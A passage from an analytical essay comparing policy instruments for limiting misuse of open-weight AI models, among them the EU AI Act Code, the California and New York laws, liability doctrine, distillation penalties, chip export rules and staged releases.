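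The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice released in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission checks signatories mainly against the Code, while other companies must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The Code had 29 signatories by February 2026, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

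The Code sets strict requirements for open-weight models. Safeguards must withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how the company releases the model. Testers must be as skilled as likely offenders and have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Refusal training alone therefore shouldn't be enough for a dangerous open-weight model. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company must not release the model, or must withdraw it if it is already out.

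The Code doesn't require a company to protect a model's weights from theft if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download, including another developer's. This makes sense because a thief would gain little, but each advance in open-weight models raises the level of capability that a company may leave unprotected.

For safeguards against misuse, a company may compare its new model under the Code only with a "safe reference model". That model must have passed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared, and there must be no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The company must also know enough about it to carry out a full assessment, and published weights alone may not be enough for that. If the new model is no more capable and no less safe than the reference model, the company can skip outside testing and some reporting.

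A competitor's dangerous model doesn't qualify as a reference, so the Code has no equivalent of OpenAI's clause about competitors. Williams and colleagues still found it unclear whether a company could use competitors' models as a baseline when judging its own misuse risks. The Commission could settle this by ruling out such comparisons.

Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, test models, and order a company to make changes or withdraw a model, as Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

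The office has few people for this work. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the AI safety unit. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

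The rules could reduce switching, the spread of altered weights and the pressure on competitors to lower their standards. But they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, and an offender in the EU can get a model from a site elsewhere. Small models can also escape the strictest duties. The Act presumes that a model is in the most advanced class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of the number of calculations is

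6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, about a quarter of the EU AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold for presuming systemic risk. Distillation can make such a model much more dangerous without raising its training compute above the threshold, so the European Commission would have to classify it by its abilities instead.

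### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. The penalty for a violation can be up to $1 million.

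The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection, so a company can write a permissive framework, including a clause that lets it relax its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker. If the company later makes a major change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This would reveal a company's decision to lower its standards in response to a competitor, but only after the decision had been made.

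California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes dangerous information only if people can already get it in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore dismiss a danger because a textbook contains the same information, but not because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. This avoids the problem in Meta's framework, under which two equally dangerous models can each look harmless because the other is available.

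New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

Both laws work mainly through publicity. Publicity led some careless network operators to improve their behaviour, but most did not change. The laws' main duties do not apply to a start-up with a very capable model and little revenue. Either state would also struggle to collect a fine from a foreign developer with no office or assets in the United States.

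### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

For many AI products, one company builds a general-purpose model and another adapts it, for example to summarise doctors' notes. A government might regulate only the second company, because that company knows how its customers use the product. This approach can make the product less safe than no rule at all, as Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, later published in the journal PNAS.

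In their model, a regulator first sets minimum safety levels for one or both companies. The two companies agree how to split the revenue. The general developer then chooses how much safety to build in, and the specialist decides whether to add more. Either can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. The full model also includes performance, but the simplest version has only safety, which customers pay for. The companies' profits are

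general developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here β₀ is the safety of the general model, β₁ is the safety of the finished product, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and δ is the general developer's share of that revenue. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the one before. If r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, the formulas give these results:

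| Rule | Safety of the general model | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Specialist must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the developer builds in a safety level of 0.25 because the specialist will add only another 0.25 whatever it receives. With a legal minimum of 0.38, the developer can do nothing and the specialist must do all the work to reach the minimum, which still leaves the specialist a small profit. The developer gives up some revenue but saves the whole cost of its own safety work, so its profit rises slightly, from 0.1875 to 0.190. The product meets the legal minimum but is about a quarter less safe than it would be without the rule.

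In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 for the specialist alone has this effect. Lower minimums change nothing, and somewhat higher ones improve safety but leave the specialist worse off. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak rule for the specialist alone will backfire. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, in which Laufer explains the work, compares this to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while placing no duties on their suppliers, who can then become less careful.

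The last row shows how regulation can help both companies. Each would gain if both did more, but without a rule the specialist would cut its effort once the developer had paid for its own share. The rule makes their agreement binding, which may be why some companies ask for regulation.

The economic model applies better to accidents than to crime because it doesn't include offenders. Someone who runs an altered AI model at home isn't a specialist who will obey a safety standard. The economic model also fits free open-weight AI models poorly. A developer that earns nothing from the companies adapting its AI model has no revenue-based reason to invest in safety, so a rule for those companies can't make it invest less. A duty on the developer would still matter, because only the developer can filter the original training data.

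### Liability

Courts can make a company pay for harm after it happens. If a developer expected to pay for all the harm its model caused, it would have good reason to choose the right safeguards even without detailed rules. In practice it pays for much less, because most victims of AI-assisted fraud never learn which model the criminal used, and many lose too little to sue. Courts may also hold only the criminal liable.

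Catastrophes create a different problem, because a developer can't lose more than its assets. Suppose leaving out a safeguard creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so a safeguard that prevents it is well worth having if it costs $20 million a year. But a developer with $10 billion in assets has an expected loss of only $1 million a year, so it saves money by leaving the safeguard out. It bears 1% of the loss, far below the 85% needed in the airline game.

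Victims can receive only a small fraction of the compensation they are due, as happened with asbestos. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. The trust set up to compensate its victims ran short of money, and by 2001 it was paying 5% of the agreed value of each claim.

Compulsory insurance would help, especially if companies shared the cost of a disaster. When the damages from an accident at an American nuclear power station exceed the operator's own insurance, the other operators must contribute to a common fund. This gives every operator a financial reason to worry about the least careful one. Leading AI developers have little such reason now. A similar fund for AI would be less effective if the developers with the weakest safeguards were abroad and didn't join.

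Courts also have to decide who caused the harm, usually by asking whether it would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If two developers' models each gave an attacker enough help, this test, applied strictly, can excuse both developers, because each can say that the other's model would have been sufficient.

English courts faced a similar difficulty with workers who had breathed asbestos dust at several employers' premises and later developed mesothelioma, a cancer. Nobody could tell which employer's dust had caused it, so none was liable under the usual test. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords held that a worker could recover from any employer that had wrongfully and materially increased the risk. Four years later, the Lords limited each employer's payment to its share of the risk. Parliament quickly reversed this for mesothelioma, so a victim could again recover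 the full amount from a single employer.

A court could use the same reasoning when an attacker combines several models, or when nobody can tell which of several private copies the attacker used. It would still have to find that each developer had been careless. For example, Claude 3 Opus wrote secure programs, and Llama 2 then added security flaws to them. Writing an ordinary program on request is hardly negligent, so Anthropic would probably not be liable, but Llama's developer might be.

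The asbestos rule isn't needed when the attacker clearly used only one model. A person who shoots a man isn't excused because a second gunman was waiting round the corner. By the same logic, a developer whose model was used in a crime shouldn't escape liability because the criminal could have used another. A company may accept the "they could have used another model" argument in its safety framework, but its lawyers shouldn't count on a court accepting it.

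A developer cannot always defend itself by showing that its competitors are equally careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the judge reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. This reasoning limits how far one developer's weak safeguards can lower the legal standard for others.

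Liability is hardest to use against foreign developers. China's Supreme People's Court requires proof that a provider of generative AI software was at fault, not just that its software caused harm, according to *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026). Under the official commentary, providers must take more care with more autonomous software. A careless Chinese developer could therefore be liable in China, but an American hospital suing it would have to prove its case there or find assets to seize elsewhere. In the United States, the easiest companies to sue are often the rich ones with closed models, and many of these companies already have stronger safeguards.

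### Penalties for copying

American politicians have proposed punishing companies that secretly train their models on the outputs of American models. Under the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, the Secretary of State would identify these companies and a government committee would vote on adding them to the Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to deal with companies on that list. Hansen (2026) supports the bill in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

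The government could act without a new law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers in July 2026 (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that also recommended penalizing illicit copying.

These measures target the use of outputs from guarded models, but fake accounts would weaken them. Hansen concedes that a listed company could keep opening fake accounts. Anthropic already refuses customers in China, so legally requiring it to do so would add little. A listing would do more damage by cutting a company off from American chips, software and business partners.

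Fedasiuk argues that Washington should punish fraud and leave distillation alone. A ban on distillation would be unenforceable, because any customer can save a model's answers and train on them later. He also thinks stopping covert copying would slow Chinese developers but not halt them, since much of their progress comes from their own engineering. If he is right, penalties could lengthen the lead time somewhat but not preserve it indefinitely.

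### Chips and export licences

Training a leading model takes a lot of computing power, so a government that controls the supply of chips can delay the training. Chinese developers had been avoiding American export controls by using Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

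Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That could substantially increase the lead time of closed models. Suppose Moonshot can match a new closed model after five months of work but must wait until its next release to publish the result. With a release every six months, the average wait is three months and the total lead is eight. With one release a year, the average wait is six months and the lead is eleven.

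The three extra months would disappear if another open-weight developer, such as DeepSeek, released an equally capable model during that time. The rule also does not address models that are already public, because removing a model's safeguards takes only a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train it. Scarcer chips would also make copying a competitor's answers more attractive, since it saves computing power.

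China could slow the spread of dangerous weights more directly, because it has authority over the companies that publish them. On October 16 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that preventing misuse is one of the stated aims. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of these technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

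The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases, so the models that offenders can most easily alter fall outside the controls once their weights are public. It also does not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Other open-source exports go through a simpler licensing procedure, which might still let officials stop an unusually dangerous release beforehand, depending on how they use it.

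### What these controls could cost

Government restrictions on a model with strong safeguards can push its users towards models with weaker ones. In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone, Fast Company Middle East reports. According to Huxiu, this encouraged European companies to adopt Chinese open-weight models that nobody could switch off. The Chinese models' lower price also attracted them. One company, Lindy, cut its running costs by about 95% when it moved from Claude to DeepSeek V4.

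Controls on open-weight models would also obstruct safety research and defensive work such as Hugging Face's investigation. Exempting approved researchers would protect part of this work, but students and small companies would find it harder to get approval than large laboratories.

The strongest objection is that such restrictions could concentrate power in a few companies. Fedasiuk warns that allowing only models that nobody could distil would protect two or three leading companies at everyone else's expense. The House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States has no open-weight alternative that matches Chinese models on price and performance. Banning Chinese models now would leave many American businesses dependent on a few closed providers, which is presumably why the committee's first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative.

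China has already threatened countermeasures over the distillation accusations. Sanctions could also make Chinese developers less careful. Moonshot filtered its training data and Z.AI gave defenders early access to GLM-5.3, though American law required neither step. A company that expects sanctions whatever it does has less reason to take such steps. Sanctions would be more useful if the US government said in advance what a company could do to avoid them or get them lifted.

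### Delaying releases and preparing for them

A government can also accept that dangerous abilities will spread and try to give defenders more time. The EU's Code lists staged access as an example of a safeguard. A developer might first offer a model to vetted users, widen access as it learns how people use the model, and publish the weights later or not at all.

Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that MiniMax left certain abilities out of the public version of its M4 model and planned to offer them separately to a limited group of Chinese research institutions. MiniMax's tests had shown that M4 could find serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. DeepSeek has published a policy that sets stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. Ma's article appeared in Chinese state media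 and relies on the companies' own descriptions.

In the earlier example of 1,000 hospitals and a five-month lead, combining a delay with faster repairs prevents more attacks than either does alone.

| Policy | Hospitals attacked |
|---|---|
| No change | 275 |
| Open-weight release two months later | 185 |
| Repairs at 150 hospitals a month | 130 |
| Both | 63 |

With both measures, defenders finish their repairs before the open-weight model appears, and the 63 victims are those attacked with the guarded model in the meantime. But the delay helps only if every developer with an equally capable open-weight model waits, while faster repairs help whatever the developers do.

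Governments need to know what a model can do before they can decide whether a delay is worthwhile. The EU's Code suggests giving a company's evaluation team at least 20 working days for most large-scale risks. AISI and its American counterpart can test models, but a test result doesn't by itself stop a release. The Commission can restrict a model, but its evaluation staff is much smaller than its advisers wanted. According to *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026), it has also been testing Chinese open-weight models to learn what they can do.

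Chang reports that the EU also plans to use automated tools to respond faster to cyberattacks. Governments could pay to repair the free software that many hospitals and businesses share, since each gains too little to pay for the work alone. Defences in biology take years to build, so spending on them would have to begin before a dangerous model appears.

Public spending doesn't always improve defences. National anti-botnet centres had no visible effect on the Conficker worm, so governments would probably do better to fund automatic updates.

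### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Route it can reduce | Reach across borders | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act and Code | Switching, altered weights, competitors' response | Foreign companies that offer models in the EU | Weak so far; enforcement began in August 2026 |
| California and New York laws | Competitors' response | Hard to enforce against companies without American assets | Weak; publicity had modest effects on network operators |
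| Liability | All five in principle | Poor against foreign companies | Substantial legal experience, but little with AI misuse |
| Penalties for copying | Use of outputs | Aimed at foreign companies, which can hide behind resellers | Good that copying occurs, weak that penalties would stop it |
| US chip rule | Switching and altered weights, by delaying new models | Data centres abroad that use American chips | Weak; mainly Moonshot's reported expectation |
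| China's draft export controls | Altered weights | Chinese developers, whose releases spread worldwide | None yet |
| Staged release | Switching and altered weights, for a time | Only developers that adopt it | Moderate for hacking, where AISI has measured the lead time |
| Public defence | None directly, but it reduces the resulting harm | Protects people at home from any country's models | Good for installed patches, mixed for public programmes |

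No single government can close the gaps in the third column. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU and more than 20 countries support a proposal, led by Finland and Norway, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The United States opposes international regulation of AI. A monitoring body couldn't force Moonshot or OpenAI to delay a model, but it could give governments shared test results and make it harder for them to excuse their own developers by pointing to developers in other countries.
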